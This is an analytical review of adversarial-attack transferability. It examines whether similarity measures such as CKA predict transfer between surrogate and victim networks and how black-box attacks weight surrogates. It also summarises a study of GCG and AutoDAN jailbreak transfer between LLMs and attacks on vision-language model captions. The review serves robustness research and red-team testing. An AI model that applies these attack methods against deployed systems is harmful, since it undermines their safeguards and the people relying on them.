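No candidate clearly meets all five conditions. The XOR pair comes closest, but the difference between the two was built into the data. Among networks trained on ordinary data, the best candidates are the robust and ordinary ResNet-50s and the pair of CIFAR-10 networks that Mahmood and colleagues tested in 2021. In both cases, the main doubt is whether transfer would stay low with better attacks and surrogates.

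| Candidate pair | Both accurate | Both fragile | Weak untargeted transfer both ways | Survives stronger attacks and other surrogates | Not due to masking or preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and quadratic models on XOR digits | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| ViT-L-16 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 | Yes | Yes | Nearly: 13.0% and 5.3% | Doubtful | Probably |
| Ordinary and robust ResNet-50 at 4/255 | Yes | Yes | Nearly: 0.4% and 5.6% | Doubtful | Probably |
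| Speech recognisers with and without self-supervised pretraining | Mostly | Yes | No: word error rates of 63–91% | No | Unclear |
| Spiking and ordinary networks | Mostly | Yes, with suitable gradients | Reportedly | Doubtful | No |
| Quantum and classical classifiers | Unclear | Unclear | No: transfers from quantum to classical | Unclear | Unclear |
| Independent vision-language models | Unclear | Yes | Unclear: most tests had demanding goals | No | Unclear |
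| ResNet-50 with and without a diffusion purifier | Yes | Yes | No: 58–91% with DDIM as surrogate | No | No |

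## Can similarity measures detect networks that respond differently?

Transfer experiments are slow, and their results depend on the attack. A similarity score would be a faster way to look for networks that respond differently. Researchers compute it by giving two networks the same pictures and comparing their activations. The score is useful for this purpose only if low similarity predicts low transfer. The popular scores predict transfer poorly, mainly because they compare networks on ordinary pictures, where different features tend to occur together.

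### What each measure compares

Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The calculation starts with a table of activations for each network, X and Y, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. After subtracting each column's average, researchers usually compute the linear version, which *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) writes as

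CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. There is an equivalent description that is easier to picture. Each network assigns a similarity to every pair of pictures, and CKA is the cosine between the two networks' lists of these similarities. As *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains, the score ignores the order of the units, any rotation of the activations, and any scaling that affects all of them equally.

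Other measures ignore different things:

- **Canonical correlation** finds the weighted sum of one network's units and the weighted sum of the other's that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. It ignores any invertible linear transformation, including one that stretches some directions more than others. A variant called SVCCA first discards directions in which the activations vary little.
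- **Procrustes distance** rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. It ignores rotation and, if researchers scale both tables to the same size first, overall scale.
- **Model stitching** joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, and measures the accuracy of the result. It ignores any difference that the small layer can correct.
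- **Gradient similarity** ignores activations altogether, except where they affect the output. It also ignores the length of the gradients and how they change as the picture moves.

SAT, the score that Hwang and colleagues used, is circular as a predictor, because computing it requires measuring transfer first.

### Small examples where the scores mislead

CKA can be 1 for two models that respond differently to the same change in input. Suppose every picture contains two special pixels of equal brightness, slightly brighter than grey in cats and slightly darker in dogs. Model A has one unit that copies the first pixel, and model B has one that copies the second. The two units have identical activations on every unaltered picture, so CKA is 1. But A's input gradient is nonzero only at the first pixel and B's only at the second, so their gradient similarity is 0. A tiny change to the first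 pixel can therefore mislead A but has no effect on B.

CKA can be high even if the two pixels don't match perfectly. With one unit per network, CKA is the squared correlation between the units. If each pixel has independent noise with 1% of the signal's variance, the correlation is 1/1.01, or 0.99, and CKA is 0.98. Canonical correlation, Procrustes distance and stitching fail here too, since they are all computed from the same activations.

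CKA can also make two identical functions look different. Let a and b be independent features with a variance of 1. One network stores them as (a, b), the other as (10a, b). The second network can divide its first weight by 10 and produce exactly the same output for every input, so all perturbations transfer. Yet

CKA = (10² + 1²) / (√2 · √(100² + 1²)) = 101/141.4 = 0.71.

Canonical correlation handles this case correctly. A proof cited in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also supports ignoring such stretching. It shows that models trained on prediction tasks with a linear last layer learn representations that are identifiable only up to an invertible linear map.

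CKA is also 1 for the rotated networks in the proof by Gupta and colleagues. Perturbed pictures do transfer between these networks, as that score suggests, but perturbations added to the activations rarely do.

A variation on the second example shows that CKA can easily miss an important difference between networks. One network stores (10a, b) and uses only b for its output. Another stores (10a, c) and uses only c, which is independent of a and b. The table compares all four pairs. The Procrustes column gives the cosine between the two activation tables after the best rotation, so 1 means a perfect fit.

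| Pair of networks | CKA | Canonical correlation | Procrustes fit | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same label read from different pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, b) and (10a, b), same output | 0.71 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Rotated activations, same output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (10a, b) and (10a, c), outputs b and c | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |

The last row assumes that b and c come from different pixels. CKA gives this pair a near-perfect score because feature a, which neither network uses, accounts for almost all the variance.

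### How reliable CKA is on real networks

CKA does well at the task it was designed for, which is matching corresponding layers in different networks. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture several times and trying to match each layer with its counterpart in another copy. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), linear CKA did so reliably, while several other measures did not. CKA also revealed relationships between layers of different architectures. However, matching two layers is much easier than telling whether they have the same weaknesses.

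In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether similarity measures detect changes that affect what a network can do. They deleted the directions in which the activations varied least and trained a simple classifier on the rest. CKA barely changed even after they had deleted most of the directions and the classifier was clearly less accurate. The problem in the last row of the table therefore also occurs in a real network. Procrustes distance, a much older method, did better overall.

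In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari and colleagues showed the opposite failure, in which moving a small group of activations can greatly reduce CKA without much effect on the network's behaviour. For example, suppose we record the activations of two independent units of equal variance on 1,000 pictures. We then copy these activations and, in the copy, move one picture's activations further and further away from the decision boundary. All the predictions stay the same, but CKA between the original and the copy falls from 1 towards roughly 0.001, because the single outlier comes to account for nearly all the variance in the copy.

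The number of pictures also affects the score. For two unrelated networks with p independent units each, tested on n pictures, the basic CKA formula gives about p/(n + p). With 1,000 units each, two such networks score about 0.5 on 1,000 pictures and 0.09 on 10,000. Corrected versions of CKA remove most of this bias. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most variants of CKA gave stable results at about 10,000 ImageNet pictures, but one that focuses on very similar pictures needed 30,000. Canonical correlation needs even more pictures, and *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) lists reliability with few samples as an advantage of CKA over canonical correlation. The same paper notes that superposition, where several features share the same units, can distort similarity scores.

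Even with enough data, a high score may not reflect similar behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues separated ImageNet pictures that two networks labelled the same from those they labelled differently. Measures that compare all the pictures at once gave *higher* similarity scores for the pictures the networks disagreed on. Only a local measure, based on each picture's ten nearest neighbours, gave a slightly lower score for those pictures.

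### Separating features that occur together

In the two-pixel example, the similarity scores don't detect the difference between the models because the pixels always agree in ordinary pictures. Image inversion, which Jones and colleagues used to compare robust networks, produces pictures in which the pixels disagree. Editing a picture of a dog until model A classifies it as a cat changes only the first pixel, so model B still classifies it as a dog.

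Nanda and colleagues turned this idea into a score in their 2022 study of shared invariances. They made pairs of pictures that produced nearly the same activations in one network, then used CKA to measure how similar a second network's activations were for the two pictures in each pair. Because both sets of activations being compared come from the second network, the score avoids the problem of matching units across networks.

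Feather and colleagues (2023) used a similar method in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a synthetic picture or sound that produces nearly the same activations in a model as a natural one. Metamers made from the late layers of many vision and hearing models were unrecognisable to people. Other models often failed to recognise them too, so each model seems to ignore some changes that others respond to. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise but did not eliminate the difference between people and models.

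These tests come closest to measuring what an attacker needs to know, but it matters which network's activations the pictures are made to match. If two pictures produce the same activations in the surrogate but different ones in the victim, the victim responds to something that the surrogate ignores. This is a reason to expect weak transfer from the victim to the surrogate, but it says little about transfer from the surrogate to the victim, which is what an attacker cares about. For example, if the surrogate uses only the first of the two special pixels, while the victim adds both and gives the first twice as much weight, pictures inverted from the surrogate would produce different activations in the victim. Yet reversing the first pixel would still make both networks misclassify the picture. Predicting transfer to the victim requires pictures that produce the same activations in the victim,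 and making them usually requires the victim's gradients.

Inversion also allows large changes to a picture. Two networks could ignore different large changes and still respond the same way to the small changes an attacker uses.

### Does CKA predict transfer?

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether CKA is related to how well attacks transfer between networks. They compared 20 convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGGs, ResNets and DenseNets. The CKA scores ranged from 0.32, for VGG11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet201, to 0.57, for SqueezeNet1_1 and MNASNet0_5, two small networks designed for efficiency. They then calculated four kinds of correlation between these scores and transfer under 14 attacks.

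No attack's success rate correlated with similarity across all the networks. Some correlations were high for AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets, but there were none for the ResNets and RegNets. The high correlations were also fragile because they could depend on small differences in success rate. For perturbations from AlexNet, for instance, the rates differed by only 7 percentage points between the attacked networks.

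This is weak evidence that CKA and transfer are unrelated, because the scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The network score also seems to average over all pairs of layers, including pairs such as a first and a last layer, which should differ even within one network. A second score, which counted only layers at similar depths, ranged more widely, from 0.40 to 0.75, but did not predict transfer any better.

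The success rates are a more serious problem. The table gives their averages for transferred attacks. PGD is the standard multi-step gradient attack, and Carlini L2 searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46% | 75% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 64% | 83% |
| Carlini L2 | 93% | 93% |

Klause and Bunzel never define success, and these figures are hard to reconcile with any usual definition. Targeted attacks should transfer less often than untargeted ones, but here they transferred more often. Attacks that barely cross the surrogate's decision boundary, such as Carlini L2, should transfer worse than PGD. Most transferred attacks had success rates between 89% and 94%, while attacks computed on the victim averaged 87%.

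The transfer figures would make more sense as the share of pictures that the victim still classified *correctly*. That would also explain why the largest and most accurate networks appeared most vulnerable. But under that reading, the direct attacks would have left accuracy at 87%, which is implausible for white-box attacks on ordinary networks. Until someone clarifies the metric, the study can't show whether CKA predicts transfer.

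Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict success rates from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For targeted black-box attacks, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual rate. For white-box attacks, it did worse than always predicting the average.

The good result probably has little to do with similarity. The researchers randomly assigned pairs of networks to training and testing, so nearly every network in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs. A network's number of layers almost identifies it, and the success of black-box attacks depended mostly on the victim and hardly on the surrogate, so the tree could learn each victim's usual success rate and repeat it. A fairer test would leave every pair that includes a given network out of training, then check whether the similarity score improves predictions for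 that network.

### Gradient similarity and smoothness

Zhang and colleagues found much stronger predictors. They trained surrogates in many ways, using adversarial training, altered pictures or labels, and penalties that make a network smoother. For each victim, they calculated how strongly four properties of the surrogates correlated with transfer. The table gives the range of these correlations across four victims on CIFAR-10.

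| Property of the surrogate | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity to the victim | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.82 |
| Smoothness | 0.42 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.03 to 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.13 | −0.26 to −0.11 |
| Attack success on the surrogate itself | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.10 |

Gradient similarity and smoothness together explained 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they explained 69% to 85%. Adding the other two properties improved the predictions only slightly.

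On CIFAR-10, gradient similarity mattered less and smoothness mattered more as the perturbations grew. This fits the theory, since a smooth surrogate's gradient stays useful over a longer distance. The pattern was less clear on ImageNette.

The correlations appear even though absolute similarity is very low. The average cosine between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 was only 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. Even so, 45.0% of untargeted perturbations transferred from the ResNet to the VGG at a limit of 4/255, and 75.6% at 8/255, using an attack with momentum. When the researchers trained the ResNet with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, the cosine rose to about 0.20, and transfer rose to 69.6% and 95.5% at the same limits. This training also makes a surrogate smoother, so the increase in transfer can't be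 attributed to the cosine alone.

Attacks can still transfer when the cosine is low, as Liu and colleagues had also found, but if one surrogate has a lower cosine than another, that is a fairly good sign that it is the worse surrogate. The experiment mainly compares ways of training surrogates, so it provides less evidence about differences between victims or architectures.

### A method that needs no weights

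Calculating gradient similarity exactly requires full access to the victim. Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, proposed a method that needs only the victim's feature vectors, the lists of activations just before its final classifier:

1. Collect feature vectors from the surrogate and the victim for the same pictures.
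2. Use UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, to turn the surrogate's vectors into a two-dimensional map.
3. Place the victim's vectors on the same map.
4. Find the point in either set that is furthest from its nearest point in the other set. That distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the score. A small distance means that the sets overlap well.

They applied it to five convolutional networks and three datasets: clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, satellite photographs, and synthetic scenes from SI-Score. The distance had a correlation of −0.56 with the victim's accuracy under attack, and they concluded that shared features make attacks more successful.

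In these data, small distances went with high accuracy under attack. If similar networks share weaknesses, small distances should instead go with *low* accuracy, which would make the correlation positive.

Even the negative correlation mostly reflects differences between the datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance was 0.69 and the average accuracy under attack was 37%, compared with 0.27 and 93% on SI-Score. Recalculating the correlation within each dataset from the published figures gives −0.14 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.04 for the satellite photographs and 0.39 for SI-Score. Only the SI-Score correlation has the expected sign and a noticeable size, and with 17 pairs it could easily be due to chance.

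The method also matches units by position, comparing the first unit of one network with the first unit of the other, and pads the shorter list with zeros. The order of units in separately trained networks is arbitrary, so two networks that differ only in this order could look unrelated. Dale and colleagues still found good overlap between five VGG-19s trained from different starting weights, so the problem may not always be severe, but CKA avoids it entirely.

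### Lowering similarity on purpose

A correlation between similarity and transfer would still not show that one causes the other. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) deliberately lowered a model's CKA and measured the effect. They attacked large language models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to find text that jailbreaks the model when added to a request.

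Among pairs of models from the same family, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.91 with transfer. Among pairs from different families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models tended to have slightly less transfer.

The 0.91 correlation may largely reflect a difference between two model families. Each of the 15 pairs from the Mistral family had an average transfer rate of at least 29%, while the other 11 pairs, almost all from the Llama family, had at most 19%. The Mistral models were also nearly identical by CKA. If every Mistral pair had a higher CKA than every other pair, this would produce a correlation of about 0.73 even if CKA were unrelated to transfer within either family. The 0.91 also excludes Hermes-2, a Mistral-family model that was much harder to attack than its relatives. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.78.

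Wertheizer and colleagues added a small adapter to a model and trained it to reduce the model's CKA with a second, unchanged model (the anchor) on 30 harmful prompts. The training objective also encouraged refusals of harmful requests and preserved normal answers. Transfer to Mistral-7B fell from 36% to 1.1%. The other four models they defended started at only 1% to 3%, so Mistral is the only real test.

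They also varied the weight of the CKA term for Mistral and left the rest of the objective unchanged:

| Weight of the CKA term | CKA on harmful prompts | Transfer rate | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Transfer disappeared even without the CKA term, so the other parts of the objective were evidently enough to stop the attacks. The two runs with the highest CKA had the least transfer. At the chosen weight, the CKA term mainly made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues report that the CKA term alone also reduced attack success to near zero, but it damaged the model's normal answers. A model that produces nonsense is hard to jailbreak for reasons unrelated to shared features.

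The defended model was also harder to attack directly. On Mistral, the success rate of white-box GCG attacks fell by 36 points, and that of another attack, AutoDAN, fell by 74. This defence mostly made the model more robust, so its success doesn't show that lower similarity reduces transfer.

### Do large models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues argued that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models differ in architecture, data and type of input. If they are right, and if shared representations mean shared weaknesses, it should become harder to find large models that respond differently from one another.

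Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. For each input, they list the k inputs most similar to it in each model and calculate the share that appears on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share six inputs, the overlap is 0.6. *From Plato to Aristotle* notes that this overlap doesn't measure the distances to those neighbours, although the theory behind the hypothesis implies that the distances should agree too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

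*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examined the claim. Large models can score higher by chance, as in the p/(n + p) calculation, and deep ones offer more pairs of layers to choose from. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the inputs so that they no longer matched between models, and used the resulting scores to correct the original ones. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trends in CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance largely disappeared, while those in nearest-neighbour measures remained. As models get larger, they become more similar in which inputs they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

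This weaker form of convergence has little direct bearing on attacks. Models A and B in the two-pixel example assign every picture the same neighbours but share no weaknesses. Two different photographs are also usually much further apart than a photograph and its perturbed version, so agreement between models about neighbours reveals little about how they respond to changes within an attacker's limit. Researchers therefore have to measure transfer between large models directly.

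Internal differences are just as hard to interpret. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and colleagues used CKA to compare vision transformers with ResNets. The transformers' layers were much more alike, from first to last, than the ResNets' layers. About the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled only the lowest quarter of a transformer's, and the transformer's last layers did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet. Yet the improved attack that Naseer and colleagues computed on a transformer still worked on a ResNet.

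### Choosing test surrogates by CKA

Despite these problems, Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using CKA to choose surrogates for security tests. Testers can't try every possible surrogate, so Cox and Bunzel recommend using at least three, including one with high CKA to the victim (about 0.55 or more) and one with low CKA (about 0.35 or less). The similar surrogates are meant to reveal weaknesses they share with the victim, and the dissimilar ones are meant to cover other parts of the space of possible attacks.

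Using varied surrogates is sensible, as the deepfake survey by Mamede and colleagues showed. But Cox and Bunzel report no experiments, and there is no good evidence that selecting surrogates with CKA works better than choosing different architectures and training methods. They rely on Klause and Bunzel's work as evidence that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks, though the random split of pairs in that work leaves this in doubt.

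The thresholds are also impractical. Both come from the extremes of the 20-network comparison, about two standard deviations from the average, so few pairs would qualify. CKA depends on the pictures, the layers and how researchers average over them, so a threshold from one study may mean something different in another.

Testers could check the proposal with a small experiment. They would choose several sets of surrogates by CKA and several at random, attack the same victims with each set, and count the pictures on which at least one of the set's perturbations misleads a victim. If the sets chosen by CKA misled victims on no more pictures than the random sets did, testers could skip calculating CKA.

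### Which measure fits which kind of access

The best choice depends on what the tester can obtain from the victim.

| Access to the victim | Useful measurement | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Gradient similarity and smoothness, and pictures inverted on the victim | Transfer can be high even when gradient similarity is low |
| Activations | CKA or canonical correlation on perturbed or inverted pictures as well as ordinary ones | Tests only the changes that the tester thought to make |
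| Class scores | An estimate of gradient similarity | Hundreds of queries for each picture |
| Top label only | Whether the victim recognises pictures inverted on the surrogate | Says more about transfer from the victim than to it |
| None | Similarity among the tester's own models | The victim may differ from all of them |

With class scores, a tester can estimate gradient similarity without ever seeing a gradient. Let d be the direction of the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and let g be the victim's unknown gradient. Moving the picture slightly forwards and backwards along d and comparing the two losses gives the slope g · d. Doing the same along random directions u gives the length of g, because the average of (g · u)² is ‖g‖²/n for a picture with n input values. The cosine is then

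cos θ ≈ (g · d) / √(n × average of (g · u)²).

With 100 random directions, this method takes 202 queries per picture and typically estimates the gradient's length to within about 7%. It needs precise scores because, for a network with 150,528 input values, the slope along a random direction is typically about 1/388 of the gradient's length. A service that rounds its scores to two decimal places would hide a slope that small.

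Anyone who can query the victim can also measure transfer directly by submitting transferred perturbations and counting the failures, so gradient similarity is most useful for explaining a low transfer rate. If the cosine is near zero, the surrogate's gradient points in the wrong direction. If it is fairly high and attacks still fail, the victim may be robust, or its response may change sharply a short distance from the original image.

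A tester with no access to the victim model has to rely on other models. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing training methods on models the attacker owns and assuming that the results carry over to the victim, since the angles between gradients obey the triangle inequality. At the angles they measured, the inequality gives almost no guarantee. If a surrogate's gradient is 82 degrees from a second model's, and the second model's is 82 degrees from the victim's, the surrogate's and victim's gradients could be anywhere from 0 to 164 degrees apart. Their measurements between different architectures broadly agreed with those within a single architecture, but this is only an empirical pattern, and a victim with unusual features is the most likely exception.

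## What an attack can do when its surrogate is a poor match

When perturbations from a surrogate fail on the victim, a tester can measure how well the two models match, rely less on the surrogate, choose or train a better one, or search for perturbations without one. On public image benchmarks, the tester usually has the victim's weights and can measure its worst-case weaknesses with a white-box attack. But a robustness test should also estimate how many of those weaknesses an attacker without the weights could find, and using a single badly matched surrogate makes that estimate far too low.

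### Finding out why transfer failed

A tester can estimate the cosine between the surrogate's and the victim's input gradients from class scores, by taking tiny steps along the surrogate's gradient and in random directions. This takes 202 queries with 100 random directions, but *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) uses only ten directions and 12 queries. With ten directions, the estimated length of the victim's gradient is typically off by about 22%, which is accurate enough to distinguish a cosine of 0.02 from 0.1, but not from 0.025.

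For Inception-v3, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the gradient. A surrogate whose direction has no higher cosine than this is useless for that picture, but a mistake in the test can produce the same result. The steps used in the test change each pixel value by about 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a fortieth of a brightness level. If the software rounds pictures to whole brightness levels, the steps disappear and the victim appears to have no gradient.

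Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) found in *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* that rounding can also weaken attacks. At a limit of 16/255, SimBA reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.2% with unrounded pictures but only to 29.0% with rounded ones. Rounding also raised the average number of queries for LeBA, which uses a surrogate, from 121 to 539.

A few controls help to separate the possible causes:

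| Control | Result | Likely cause of low transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Put a copy of the surrogate in the victim's place, with the victim's resizing and rounding | Perturbations fail on the copy | Preprocessing |
| Attack the surrogate with a search that uses no gradients | It succeeds on pictures where the gradient attack fails | Masked gradients in the surrogate |
| Attack the victim with the same search | It succeeds, although the victim's measured gradient is almost zero | Masked gradients in the victim, or steps too small to measure them |
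| Attack the victim with the same search | It succeeds, the victim's gradient looks normal and the cosine is near chance | A poor match |
| Attack the victim with the same search and a white-box attack | Both fail | A victim that is robust at this limit |

### Weighting the surrogate by its measured alignment

Cheng, Dong and colleagues use the estimated cosine to decide how far to trust the surrogate. Their method, P-RGF, estimates the victim's gradient by measuring the slope of its loss along q directions, then adding up these directions in proportion to their slopes. Each direction is a mixture:

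u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, r is a random direction perpendicular to it, and λ is the surrogate's weight. For a cosine of α and a picture with n input values, the best weight is

- λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(n + 2q − 2);
- λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(n + 2q − 2);
- λ = (1 − α²)(α²(n + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²nq − α⁴n(n + 2q − 2) − 1) in between.

If the cosine is negative, the method first reverses v. If the weight is 1, it follows the surrogate's gradient and skips the q queries.

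For Inception-v3, n is 268,203, and the researchers set q to 50. With these values, the method ignores the surrogate if the cosine is below 0.0019 and uses only the surrogate if the cosine is above 0.0192. The last column below gives the typical cosine between the resulting direction and the victim's true gradient, calculated from their theorem.

| Surrogate's cosine | Weight λ | Cosine of the resulting direction |
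|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.016 |
| 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.070 | 1 | 0.070 |

The upper threshold is so low because random directions are very inefficient. Fifty of them yield a direction with a cosine of only 0.014. Random probing would need about 1,300 queries per step to match a surrogate with a cosine of 0.07, the rough figure from the GFCS query counts. A surrogate can therefore be a poor match by ordinary standards and still be much better than random probing.

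Improving the search that doesn't use a surrogate raises the threshold. Cheng, Dong and colleagues also ran a version that draws its random directions from 7,500 low-resolution patterns. If these patterns contained a fifth of the squared length of the victim's gradient, the method would use the surrogate alone only if the surrogate's cosine were at least about 0.051.

They tested this version with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and the same l2 limit as in the main GFCS experiments. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks. Every version succeeded on at least 98% of pictures.

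| Victim | No surrogate | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Measured weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 910 | 1,047 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 372 | 634 | 250 |
| ResNet-50 | 429 | 552 | 232 |

With the fixed weight, using the surrogate was worse than using none on all three victims, while the measured weight saved 29% to 46% of the queries. The surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start of an attack and became less useful as the picture changed. A tester who measures alignment only on the original picture will therefore overestimate how much the surrogate can help later.

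*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) confirms that attacks need fewer queries when the surrogate's gradient is closer to the victim's. A surrogate can also help when the victim returns only labels. *Guessing Smart* (2018) describes a random search that favours directions derived from a surrogate. With a poor surrogate, this search only slows down, whereas a pure transfer attack fails.

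### Using the surrogate as a first guess

A gradient describes a surrogate's response at one point, but a tester can compute its loss for every allowed picture. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues used this in P-BO, a form of Bayesian optimisation. This kind of search builds a statistical model of an unknown function from a few measurements and uses it to choose the next one. P-BO works as follows:

1. Query the victim with ten randomly perturbed pictures within the limit.
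2. Predict the victim's loss for every other allowed picture as λ times the surrogate's loss, plus a correction based on the errors of this prediction so far.
3. Query the picture for which the predicted loss plus a bonus for uncertainty is highest.
4. Update λ and the correction, and repeat.

The method comes with a bound on regret, the total amount by which the queries fall short of the highest loss within the limit. After T queries, with the surrogate at weight λ, the regret is at most

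‖f − λf′‖ · √(8Tγ / log(1 + σ⁻²)).

Here f is the victim's loss and f′ the surrogate's, γ measures how much T queries can reveal, and σ is the noise level assumed in the model. The norm ‖·‖ is larger for functions that are large or change rapidly. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the gap between the victim's loss and the weighted surrogate loss.

At full weight, the surrogate improves the bound only if this gap is smaller than ‖f‖, the value without a surrogate. Suppose both losses are linear, and their gradients have equal length and a cosine of c between them. Full weight then multiplies the bound by √(2 − 2c), so the surrogate helps only if c is above 0.5. The best weight is c, which multiplies the bound by √(1 − c²). With a cosine of 0.07, full weight makes the bound 36% worse, while the best weight improves it by only 0.2%, so choosing the weight well mainly protects the search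 from a bad surrogate.

P-BO chooses the weight that best fits the replies so far, because it can't calculate the best weight directly without knowing f. It first rescales the two sets of losses to the same mean and spread, so the weight behaves roughly like a correlation between them.

After a few queries, the weight was about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, and it was lower for a vision transformer than for the convolutional victims. These weights are much higher than typical gradient cosines. Losses can agree over a wide region even when the gradients at one picture barely do, and the surrogate had predicted a high loss for many of the queried pictures.

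The table gives success rates on ImageNet with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, at most 1,000 queries and a search restricted to low-resolution patterns.

| Method | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated transfer attempts, without learning from the replies | 39.8% | 64.8% | 25.6% |
| Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate | 94.1% | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| Surrogate at full weight | 85.4% | 86.8% | 67.5% |
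| Surrogate at adapted weight | 94.4% | 98.8% | 88.2% |

As in the linear example, full weight made the attack worse and the adapted weight helped a little. The adapted weight cut the average number of queries from 104 to 81 for Inception-v3 and from 170 to 148 for the transformer, but most of the success came from the search itself.

The surrogate was far more useful on CIFAR-10, where it reduced the average number of queries from 81–93 to 14–19. The median was 11, and the first ten queries are random, so at least half of the attacks needed no more than one picture chosen with the surrogate's help. Even an adversarially trained surrogate, a poor match for these ordinary victims, reduced the average to 59–66.

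P-BO also worked on vision-language models, although independently developed ones had seemed to share few weaknesses to image attacks. The attack aimed to remove the main object from a model's caption. With MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate, the success rate rose from 68.3% to 95.8% against InstructBLIP and from 79.2% to 90.8% against mPLUG-Owl. MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP both use the vision encoder from an earlier model, BLIP-2, which probably explains part of the larger gain against InstructBLIP.

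*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes another remedy for biased surrogates. An attack learns a distribution of perturbations on surrogates, transfers only part of it, and adjusts the rest to the victim model.

### Choosing among several surrogates

A tester with many models available can look for a better match before attacking. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, measured how much this helps among 48 ImageNet models. They argued that success rates are misleading because a robust surrogate needs large perturbations, which fool almost any weaker victim. They therefore took only the direction of each perturbation from the surrogate and found the shortest distance along it that fooled the victim.

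Their score compares the average distance with those of two other attacks:

score = (search without a surrogate − transfer) / (search without a surrogate − white-box)

A score of 1 means transfer is as good as a white-box attack, and 0 means it is as good as a label-only search with 2,000 queries. If the average distances are 0.5 for the white-box attack, 10.5 for the search and 12.5 for transfer, the score is −0.2.

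The researchers excluded surrogates from the victim's own family. The table gives the scores for DI, an attack that randomly alters the picture at each step to improve transfer.

| How the tester chooses | One surrogate | Three surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| By agreement with the victim's labels on 200 ordinary pictures | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| By transfer to the tester's other models | 0.38 | 0.62 |
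| By both | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Best choice, made afterwards | 0.52 | 0.72 |

On average, a single random surrogate was worse than none. A few pictures that need very large perturbations can make the average worse, so this doesn't mean that the surrogate failed on most pictures. The search also used 2,000 queries, while transfer needs only a few to find the right distance.

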